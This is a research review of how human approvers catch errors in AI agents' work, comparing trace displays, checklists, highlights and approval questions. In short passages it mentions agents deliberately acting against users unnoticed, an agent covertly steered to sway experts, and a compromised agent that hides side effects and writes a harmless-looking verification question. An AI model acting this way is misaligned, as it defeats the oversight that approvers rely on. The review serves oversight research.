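The dark-patterns study also shows why an error's location matters. Some supervisors looked only at the product Operator had selected and overlooked manipulative claims attached to the others. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. Another said, "I did not even see other ones". Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. If it is common, approvers will be better at judging what an agent did than at noticing what it failed to consider. A study that plants errors only in the agent's chosen actions would miss that weakness.

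An approver can get another chance to catch an error if it carries into later steps. When the shopping site added an extra item to the basket, 70% of participants working alone noticed and corrected it. One participant explained that they had meant to buy one item and would have undone the second immediately. People could see that the basket didn't match what they wanted without understanding how the site had caused the error. This second chance helps only if it comes before a payment or deletion makes the error permanent.

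Carrying an error forward can also hide it. If an agent misreads a currency at the start of a report, all the later totals will agree with one another, and an approver who checks only for consistency will find nothing wrong. Researchers need to record where an error begins, where an approver could first notice it and when it becomes too late to prevent the harm. Otherwise, two studies might both call an error "early" even though one gives approvers five chances to notice it and the other gives them one.

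These errors are all mistakes, but agents can also act against the user deliberately. *Coding With "Enemy"*, a study with over 100 participants, found that most developers failed to detect when an agent did this.

### Choices with no right answer

Some of an agent's choices can't be classed as correct or faulty. An analyst measuring farm productivity, for instance, might reasonably use crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of what happens when an agent favours one such option.

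*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, analysing an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Besides the choice of productivity measure, they covered how to compare the farms and which ones to include (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

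A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. The researchers put these preferences in instructions hidden from participants. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, the researchers also instructed the agent to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

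Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, we would expect 50%, however popular each option was, because a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured. For example, if 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare by themselves, 80% would agree with the agent when it favoured that measure and 20% would agree when it favoured the other, an average of 50%. Switching the agent's preference to a given option therefore raised the probability that participants chose it from 14% to 86% on average, an increase of 72 percentage points.

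This measures deference, not missed errors. Both options were defensible, so analysts had no error to accept or catch. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance normally assumes there is a right answer. Without one, detection rates, false alarm rates and d' are undefined. The trial does not show that experts would accept 86% of an agent's faulty choices, because a faulty choice would give them grounds to object. Following the agent may be sensible when two options are equally good and the analyst has better uses for the time.

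The deference still affected the final recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four preferences alone predicted 82% of them, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. We can't tell from the trial whether they found those arguments convincing or went along with the agent and used its arguments afterwards.

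KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This is a weakness, because registering a plan beforehand prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, but late registration is unlikely to explain a 72-point difference. A more important limit is that the agent never favoured a clearly worse option in the trial. Adding a few decisions where it does would show whether the people who defer on open questions are also the ones who miss errors.

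### Inserted errors or natural ones

When there is a right answer, researchers still have to decide whether to insert errors or collect ones that agents made themselves. Inserting them allows a fair comparison between faulty and correct work. Dissanayake and colleagues could give one programmer the refunds function with its defect and another the same function without it. Natural errors rarely come with a matching correct version. An agent tends to fail on harder tasks, perhaps after several false starts, so a failed run may be longer and messier than a successful one. Approvers might then reject failed runs because they look messy, and the study would count those rejections as errors found.

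A confused agent may repeat a step, change its approach or describe its result vaguely, and an approver at work can use these signs to spot a mistake. A researcher who corrupts one line of a smooth, successful run produces an error without them, which makes the experiment less realistic and could make the error unusually hard to catch. The same edit could also make the error unusually easy to catch if the agent's explanation still describes the original line. An agent that has misunderstood a task is likely to make the same mistake in both its work and its explanation, so there would be no such mismatch to notice. We therefore can't assume that inserted errors are consistently harder or easier to catch than natural ones.

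Inserting errors also makes it easier to establish which items contain mistakes. Suppose a study of natural errors treats 100 runs as correct because they passed an automatic test, but ten contain faults that the test can't detect. An approver who spots all ten and accepts the other 90 gets a false alarm rate of 10%, when the real rate is zero. This kind of mislabelling distorts the scores of the most careful approvers most. Inserting errors reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the agent may have made a mistake in the supposedly clean part of an item.

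The main argument for natural errors is that they show which mistakes agents make and how often. With inserted errors, the researcher chooses the mixture, which can determine the result. Suppose 80% of an agent's silent defects were like the one in the class-times function, which had a repair rate of 8%, and 20% were like the one in the refunds function, which had a rate of 75%. Programmers would repair about 22% of the agent's defects. If the proportions were reversed, the same programmers would repair about 62%. The published figure of 39% gives the six defects almost equal weight, and there is no reason to think that a real agent would produce them equally often.

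Code size is another difference. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that short functions do not capture the scale or uncertainty of real software development, and they recommend studying natural failures in larger projects. An approver can read every line of a short function, but in a large project they must choose which files to read and can miss a defect they would have recognised at once, because it is in a file they never open.

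Even natural errors can become outdated. Tang and colleagues note that developers update agents frequently, which may change the weaknesses their study found. The current version of an agent may no longer make the mistakes collected from last year's version. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could use an agent's own wrong answers because their tasks had known answers, but many of the tasks people give agents have none.

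A sensible compromise is to base planted errors on natural ones. Researchers would collect recent mistakes, record how often each kind occurs, and reproduce each mistake in an item that also exists in a correct version. This keeps the matched comparison without relying on anyone to invent the errors. Researchers could then show some of the original failures to a separate group of approvers. If people caught the originals and the copies at similar rates, that would support Mills's assumption that planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones.

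## How the display of the agent's work affects detection

Approvers can catch a mistake only if they have access to evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long agent runs, found that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. A person reading the record might have done better, if they could find the contradiction among all the other steps. In the other 28% of failed runs, any reader would have had to look outside the record for evidence of the error.

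Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on how to present the record of an agent's work so that people find the errors. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its ordinary trace consists of the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The errors came from real runs.

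### What people missed in the ordinary trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as someone might when leaving agents to work in the background. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza produced a wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task were wrong.

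The aquarium request leaves out the dates and where the family lives, though it looks complete because it gives the number of adults, the ages of the two children and the number of visits. Ticket prices vary from day to day, and visitors from Washington State have to tick a box to claim residency, so the agent made its own assumptions about the missing details. In six attempts, it also failed to find the youth price and used an estimate.

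Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the correct answer. Three noticed that prices varied by day, but they disagreed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. One of them found out because the agent brought it up, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

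Approvers could not have guessed these assumptions from the request. The agent consistently treated the family as non-residents at the aquarium, where residents must tick a box, and as residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page.

The closest figure to a detection rate is the three out of six participants who noticed the estimated price. The ten failures in twelve attempts are not a detection rate, because they combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' misses and include people who spotted a problem but couldn't fix it.

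In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the trace wrongly listed three items as added to the basket when the browser showed only two. The participant believed the trace. A tidier version of it would have repeated the mistake, so the participant could have caught it only by looking at the basket.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Some noticed problems but let them go. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

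### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answers were correct. The questions came from AssistantBench, a collection of realistic web-research tasks with known answers.

The flowchart focuses on the agent's process. Each box is an action, such as looking up a hike's reviews, and the arrows show the order. The cited summary is a short text that explains the answer and outlines what the agent did. Its underlined phrases open the relevant screenshots.

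The checklist, which the researchers call a specification, focuses on the outcome. It lists the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent met. If someone wants the price of a train ticket for a Friday, for example, one requirement is that the agent searched only Friday trains. Below the requirements, the checklist shows the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum membership doesn't need to cover guests.

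The researchers prepared all three displays by hand and highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots. Participants could always open the ordinary trace as well. Each participant saw three runs per format, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Format | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
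| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People seemed to do better with the cited summary than with the flowchart, catching 13 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but they also raised twice as many false alarms. Sensitivity (d') is about 1.1 for the flowchart and 1.0 for the cited summary, while the criterion (c) falls from 0.83 to 0.46. Citations may therefore have made people more willing to reject answers without making them better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

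The marking could also have produced that shift, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" for only some tasks. With the cited summary, they accepted it for both wrong answers but not for the correct one. With the flowchart, they accepted it for one of the two wrong answers and for the correct one. Someone who chose "insufficient" every time would therefore have detection and false alarm rates of 100% with the cited summary, but a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 0% with the flowchart. The more often participants were unsure, the more the marking would make the cited summary appear to cause suspicion.

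The checklist did better on both measures. After a log-linear correction, needed because no one using the checklist raised a false alarm, d' is about 2.1 for the checklist and 0.9 for each of the other two. But the checklist's d' depends on twelve people's judgments of a single correct run, and one false alarm would have reduced it to 1.6.

Each format also had its own tasks, so the checklist may have had easier errors. In one of the checklist's wrong runs, the agent listed five gyms near a museum when only two met the requirements, so an approver could catch the error by checking any of the other three. In one of the flowchart's runs, the agent linked to the wrong set of dog-genome files, an error that is hard to recognise without knowing how such databases work. The 26-point gap between the flowchart and the checklist also has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, even ignoring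 the difference in tasks.

People also took longer with the checklist and turned to the ordinary trace eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Some complained that the checklist removed the answer from its context. That may have helped them by sending them back to the evidence, but the study can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the extra checking.

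### The combined interface

The third study was a fairer comparison. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited twelve new people and rotated two sets of four tasks between the ordinary trace and a new interface. They also used runs from GPT-5 instead of the older GPT-4o. The new interface kept the whole trace and added the checklist, a short cited summary and highlights. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

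The new interface did not help people catch more errors. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and the rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% could easily be due to chance.

The researchers report that people found errors faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds to make a correct rejection, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. The difference is 0.65 standard deviations, but the interval runs from 1.54 faster to 0.12 slower, so there may be no improvement. The comparison also covers only the errors that people caught, so the times could differ because people caught easier errors with one display than with the other.

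Participants' confidence changed in a more worrying way. They rated it from 1 to 7 after each verdict:

| Verdict | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they wrongly accepted the agent's work than when they rightly accepted it. This difference disappeared with the new interface, so a company could no longer use it, for instance by sending low-confidence approvals to a second person.

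The evidence for this is thin. Confidence in wrong acceptances rose from 3.64 to 4.82, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. That estimate comes from only 11 verdicts per display, some from the same people. It is also the only one of nine reported effects whose interval excludes zero. If the interface had no effect on anything and the nine results were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one such result.

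Participants could also use the web freely, and many worked out the answer themselves. This would narrow any difference between the displays, because someone who redoes the task relies less on the agent's account. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### When a sensible process reassures people

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had taken a sensible approach. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another that they might have followed a similar process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think that displays that focus on the process encourage this reasoning, because a summary of the steps can hide mistakes in carrying them out.

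An agent can open the right website, look for the right table and then misread a figure, and on a flowchart that run looks exactly like a successful one. The participants' reasoning is still understandable, because a sensible process is good evidence of a correct answer if failed runs usually look less sensible.

Showing the agent's process can still expose errors in that process. One task asked for hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant correctly rejected the answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. This would explain why another participant found the flowchart useful only for catching steps based on a wrong overall assumption.

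The checklist can also mislead people because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick. An approver might take the tick for an independent check when it only repeats the agent's mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they did not test a version without the ticks. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, although none of these shows whether the agent read the page correctly.

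A larger experiment supports the idea that people judge an explanation by whether it hangs together. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one explanation each. A model had judged whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, and the explanation gave its reasoning. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an essential step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error:

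| Explanation | Share flagged as faulty | d' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |

The result is also relevant to Ghosh and colleagues' study of plan errors, in which each kind of error appeared in only one task. Park and colleagues tested each kind in many scenarios, and people did overlook missing steps most often. Missing steps were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models. A missing step can be harder to notice than a contradiction, which is visible on the page, because an explanation with a gap can still read smoothly.

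A confident tone cut the odds that people would flag an error by about 40% compared with a neutral one. The estimate combines sound and faulty explanations, so people may have become more reluctant to object to anything rather than worse at noticing errors.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the model's moral verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. They interpret this as agreement making people less careful. But noticing an invented detail could instead have led people to disagree with the verdict. Making a moral judgement is also very different from checking a ticket price, which a participant can look up.

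### Does showing the reasoning make people accept more?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested reasoning displays on questions that participants mostly could not answer themselves. The participants were 125 high-school graduates, and the questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong. Depending on their group, participants saw each answer alone or with the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against it.

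| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| Raw reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, although the four-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance with about 100 judgements per group. The results for raw reasoning don't fit the conclusion, because acceptance of correct answers rose by 15 points while acceptance of wrong ones didn't change. People's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, measured by d', rose from about 0.2 to 0.6, but they caught no more of the wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest,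 at 47%, when people saw arguments for both sides.

When people found the raw reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. Most of the answers in the unhelpful group were wrong, so confusing reasoning may have served as a warning. Tidying up an agent's reasoning could remove that warning.

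In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants sometimes had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. In those cases, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The increase of about four points is modest, and agreeing with the AI is not the same as accepting an error. Still, there seems to be little reason for an explanation that omits a crucial fact to make people who know that fact more likely to agree. Brief and extensive reasoning had almost the same effect, so showing shorter reasoning may save approvers time without making them more sceptical.

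### Highlights

The experiment in *HoT* (2025) suggests that highlighting a long trace to make it readable can be harmful. Models marked the facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. The plain version of each answer was the same text with the marks deleted. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, with two minutes per answer.

Students with highlights caught 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% for students without them. They also accepted more of the correct answers (84% against 79%) and decided about 15 seconds sooner. With highlights, d' falls from 1.4 to 1.1 and c rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so most of the change is a shift towards acceptance, with perhaps some loss of ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones. This may be because highlights show that the model used facts from the question, and readers mistake that for evidence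 that it used them correctly.

*HoT* defends the highlights by arguing that models are right more often than wrong. On these figures, highlighting improves overall accuracy when fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy treats wrongly accepting an answer and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad, which is unreasonable if accepting means deleting a database.

The new Magentic-UI interface also used highlights, and its users were quicker and more confident too. They did not catch fewer errors, but the study had only 24 verdicts on wrong answers for each display, so it could easily have missed a drop as large as the 17 points in *HoT*.

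### Why graphs help in some experiments and not in others

The flowchart's poor result seems to conflict with an experiment by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems, most with a planted error in one step. Some students read the solution as ordinary text. Others used one of three interactive versions: a graph, a sequence of code-like lines, or text that they could go through one step at a time.

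Students judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly with the graph and 73.5% with ordinary text. But nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the score for any format. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment also provides very little information about false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues also asked students to name the faulty step. Students named the right step 85% of the time with the graph and 66% of the time with ordinary text. This is much better evidence that the graph helped, because nobody can reliably name the faulty step by rejecting everything. The paper reports exactly the same test statistic for judging correctness, naming the step and response time, which is probably a copying error. But separate comparisons between the graph and ordinary text also favour the graph for judging correctness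 and naming the step.

We can't credit the improvement to the graph alone, because all three interactive versions put the problem beside the solution, summarised the given facts and used the same colour for a quantity in both the problem and the solution. Students did nearly as well with the interactive text as with the graph, at 80.6%, and the differences between the three interactive versions were not statistically significant. Seeing the facts while checking each step may have mattered more than the graph's boxes and arrows.

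*Graphionale* (2026) isolates the effect of format better by presenting the same argument for each answer either as a graph or as organised text. The 204 participants answered a question, saw the AI's reasoning and could then change their answer. For five of the 15 questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

On verbal logic puzzles, people with the graph followed the wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often overall and 20 points less often on hard questions. But on visual puzzles, where people had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes, those with the graph rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often and replaced wrong reasoning with the right answer 23 points less often.

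The likely explanation is that a graph helps when it shows the mistake. In a verbal puzzle, each box contains a claim and each arrow an inference, so a reader can check whether one claim follows from another. In a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in words, and the reader has to compare each description with the puzzle's picture.

The same explanation would reconcile Zhou's graph with the Magentic-UI flowchart. In the mathematics problems, the wrong number or operation was in one of the boxes. In the flowchart, a box might say that the agent had looked up a price, while the evidence that it had misread the price was in a screenshot or on a website. Nobody has tested this directly. An experimenter could draw two flowcharts of each faulty run, one showing only the actions and one also showing the values the agent read and used.

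Participants in *Graphionale* were more satisfied with the less effective format. They were less satisfied with the graph on verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on visual puzzles, where it did harm. They spent less time on the visual puzzles with the graph, 28 seconds compared with 37 without it. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants liked the checklist best on average and caught the most errors with it. But when eight of them ranked the formats by how well they would support checking, the ordinary trace came first.

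An experiment can also fail to find a difference between displays because its errors are so easy to catch that scores have almost no room to improve. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants judged 17 of 18 items correctly with raw reasoning, 16 of 18 with a timeline and 17 of 18 with another visual layout. *ReTrace* attributes the high scores to questions that were easy to verify.

### Following a run is not the same as checking it

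Many new displays aim to help people understand what an agent did. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people looked up answers to questions about agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with the paper's new display and 80% with an existing one, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145.

Those questions told participants what to look for, whereas an approver has to decide that without help. In the aquarium task, someone could have accurately described every step the agent took without realising that the residency assumption mattered.

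Automatic warnings have a similar limit. The display described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) marks failed actions in red, which should help people notice a command that crashes. But when an agent estimates a price and carries on, no action has failed, so the display has nothing to mark.

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to see more of what the agent had not done, including information it had failed to find and sources it had not consulted. All twelve people in the third study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One explained that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The list of assumptions partly meets this need by showing approvers where the agent could have chosen differently, but it can include only assumptions that a person or another program has identified.

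In all these experiments, people looked at the display because judging the agent's work was their task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners about how they supervise agents at work. Several said they skip the agent's reasoning or give up on it because it is too long or takes too much attention. One said that following it too closely would turn them from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

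## Questions that approvers must answer before they approve

Making the agent's reasoning clearer doesn't help approvers who skip it. Cognitive forcing functions, which are meant for these people, withhold the "approve" button or the AI's answer until the person has made their own decision, waited a set time or answered a question.

Approvers who find checking tedious can ignore extra information, such as an explanation, but a forcing function requires them to answer a question before they can approve. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

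In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. They took it from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. In their experiment, 199 people chose which ingredient to remove from a meal. Participants followed wrong AI advice 48% of the time when they had to request it, wait for it or make their own choice before seeing it, compared with 64% when they saw it immediately with an explanation.

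*AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In both experiments, people judged a single recommendation. An agent's plan has several steps, so a question must also direct the approver to the right step.

### One plan as a participant saw it

Ghosh and colleagues tested two questions about plans. In their task on product reviews, the participant plays a researcher reporting to the designers of a productivity app. The reviews run to 971 words, and many are complaints about notes that don't sync or reminders that vanish. Clicking "AI Assist Me" brings up a six-step plan and a 521-word draft. The planted error is in step five, which tells the AI to emphasise what users commonly praise. As a result, the draft describes happy users and plays down the complaints.

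The participant rates how well they understand the plan and how ready the plan and draft are, from 1 (not ready at all) to 5 (ready to use as is). The next screen depends on their group:

| Group | People | What they must do before continuing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No question | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Pick at least one step and say what the AI assumed in proposing it |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed |
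| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

For the assumptions question, people could tick either of two suggested assumptions or write their own. Neither question had a right answer. Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote feedback on the plan and draft, or "No feedback" if they had none.

The researchers had told participants that good feedback could earn a bonus, so even people who only had to click "Proceed" had a reason to look for faults. They also had a box for reporting them. They were probably more careful than someone who clicks "accept" at work, which limited how much either question could help.

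### The raw results

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, the only two groups that differed significantly on this measure. The group with no question fell in between.

According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". But a reduction means that people overrelied less with the question than with no question. The raw results could mean that the assumptions question reduced overreliance, that the what-if question increased it, or both.

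The published test statistic implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points between the two question groups. The test treats 285 verdicts on faulty plans as independent, although 95 people gave three each. If the correlation between verdicts from the same person were above roughly 0.24, the gap would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Dropouts may have affected the comparison too. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups must have started at almost the same size. The assumptions group finished with 15 fewer people than the group with no question. If the people who left were impatient, those who stayed would look more careful whatever they had been asked. The effort of answering can't fully explain the difference in dropouts, because the group with both questions finished with 59 people.

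The assumptions group also had the fewest false alarms, but the differences were not significant. Only two plans were sound, and one of them was a warm-up based on a 22-word note about library services.

One raw result favours the assumptions question. People who answered it were significantly more likely to change their readiness rating than people who were asked no question. However, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for individual traits and tasks. The measure also counts any change, so someone who talked themselves into accepting a faulty plan scores the same as someone who spotted the fault.

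### The adjusted model points the other way

The paper's appendix includes a mixed-effects model that covers sound and faulty plans together. In that model, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumptions question than with no question (odds ratio 0.45, interval 0.27 to 0.75). If half of the people with no question gave accurate feedback, this ratio would mean that about 31% did so after the assumptions question.

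The model reverses the order of all four groups:

| Group | Rank by raw accuracy | Accuracy in the adjusted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| No question | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% |

The paper nevertheless describes the two analyses as consistent. The appendix's wording supports the suspicion that the model's labels for right and wrong answers are reversed. It describes the assumptions group's low score as a good result, saying that the question "reduced their likelihood of incorrectly detecting" errors. It also describes the same odds ratio, for people who changed their readiness rating, as lower accuracy in one place and fewer mistakes in another.

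Reversing the labels doesn't explain all the results. In the published model, open-minded thinkers give less accurate feedback, which is surprising, and people who enjoy hard thinking give slightly more accurate feedback, as one would expect. Reversing the labels would remove the first surprise but create another. The appendix also gives two very different p-values, 0.002 and 0.33, for the comparison between the assumptions question and no question. A correction for multiple comparisons would not normally produce so large a gap.

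If the labels are reversed, the assumptions question roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, and the headline claim has better support than the raw comparisons give it. If the labels are correct, the question made people's feedback less accurate and the headline claim is wrong. For now, we can conclude at most that people seem to have missed fewer planted errors after the assumptions question than after the what-if question. We could tell which reading is right if we knew how many errors each group saw and how many it caught.

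### Thinking harder or getting a hint

Even a clear advantage for the assumptions question would not show that thinking about assumptions helps, because some of the suggested answers hinted at the errors. Under the faulty step in the product-review plan, one option was that highlighting positives matters most for the team's confidence, and the other was that a balanced view is more persuasive. Anyone who read both would see that the plan might be one-sided. The plan for the council minutes left out follow-up tasks, and a suggested assumption under its last step, "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", practically named the missing step.

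GPT-4o wrote both the plans and these options. Participants had to open only one step, so some may never have seen the clues, but on average they opened more than one.

The what-if question used the same template for every plan and gave no such clues. It may have steered people away from errors. Someone looking for the most critical step has little reason to choose a foolish one and can't choose one that the plan leaves out. Asking what would happen if a step failed also implies that the step is worth having. This might explain the what-if group's poor raw result, but nobody has tested this. An experimenter could separate the effect of the hints from the effect of having to think of an answer by showing one group the suggested assumptions without requiring an answer, and asking another group to name an assumption without any suggestions.

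Both questions may also help by getting people to read the plan. Ghosh and colleagues watched another 12 people work through some of the tasks. Four began with the plan, five concentrated on the draft, and three looked at the plan only when they needed it. Answering either question often led participants to steps they had not read and back to the source material.

A forcing function also makes people pause, and the pause alone might help. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) compared requiring people to do some work first with making them wait. Its 398 participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week. One group could have the AI write text only after drafting a position and a supporting argument. Another group got the same access after a similar wait, whatever they had written. Participants then judged eight AI-written passages without AI help. Four passages misreported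 the evidence or drew an unwarranted conclusion from it.

Across all conditions, participants identified 49% of the faulty passages. Those who had to do their own work first were about as accurate as those who only had to wait, but they finished checking sooner and were better at saying what kind of error they had found. The comparison is imperfect because Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without getting the extra access. Participants also did the required work before writing, not before giving a verdict, so an approval question could have a different effect.

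### What participants found helpful

According to the abstract of the plan study, participants found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the ratings from people who answered only one of the two did not differ significantly. People who answered both questions rated them as significantly more helpful than people who answered either one alone. In the interviews, six of the 12 people liked the assumptions question best and four liked the what-if question best.

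These opinions are a poor basis for choosing a question. The group with both questions gave the highest helpfulness ratings, but it did not overrely significantly less than the group with none. The interviewees had also reviewed the same two plans three times, each time with a different question or none. They may therefore have credited a question with something they noticed because they were rereading.

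### Checking that the approver understands

Approvers can answer the assumptions and what-if questions without understanding the plan, because any answer is acceptable. A comprehension check uses a question with a right answer. For example, before an agent deletes a folder, the interface could require the approver to list the files that will be gone, then compare that list with the files the command would delete.

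Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a pilot of this idea in high-school computer science classes. The pilot compares an ordinary confirmation prompt with one that asks students to predict what the action will do and one where the agent writes the verification question. The planted misbehaviours include hidden changes to a command's settings, side effects that the agent doesn't mention, and misleading summaries. The pilot counts catches and false alarms. The published abstract gives no results, so the pilot is not yet evidence that comprehension checks work.

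The pilot also covers the case where a compromised agent writes the question. An agent that has hidden a side effect could ask about a harmless part of the command, and the approver would answer correctly and approve. An honest agent that has misunderstood the task could also write a useless question, because it may not know which part to ask about. Basing the question on separate software's analysis of what the command does would be safer than basing it on the agent's description.

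### Time, irritation and habit

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that each added an obstacle. One version required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another showed its answer only while the user held down four keys. All six increased workload and the time taken. Chen and Gero planted no errors, so the study doesn't show whether the obstacles help people detect them.

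Approvers may recover some of the extra time when they check the agent's work. In Su and colleagues' study, people who had to do their own work first spent longer writing but less time checking, and their total time did not differ significantly from the other groups'. In the plan study, the four groups reported similar overall workloads, but participants reviewed only five plans in about an hour. If an agent asks for approval 200 times in a session and each question takes 20 seconds, the questions alone take about 67 minutes.

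People who find these required questions intolerable can often turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this setting, known as "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Even if required questions double the detection rate among people who keep them on, they could let more errors through overall if they lead enough others to turn approvals off. An experiment in which nobody can skip the questions won't detect this effect.

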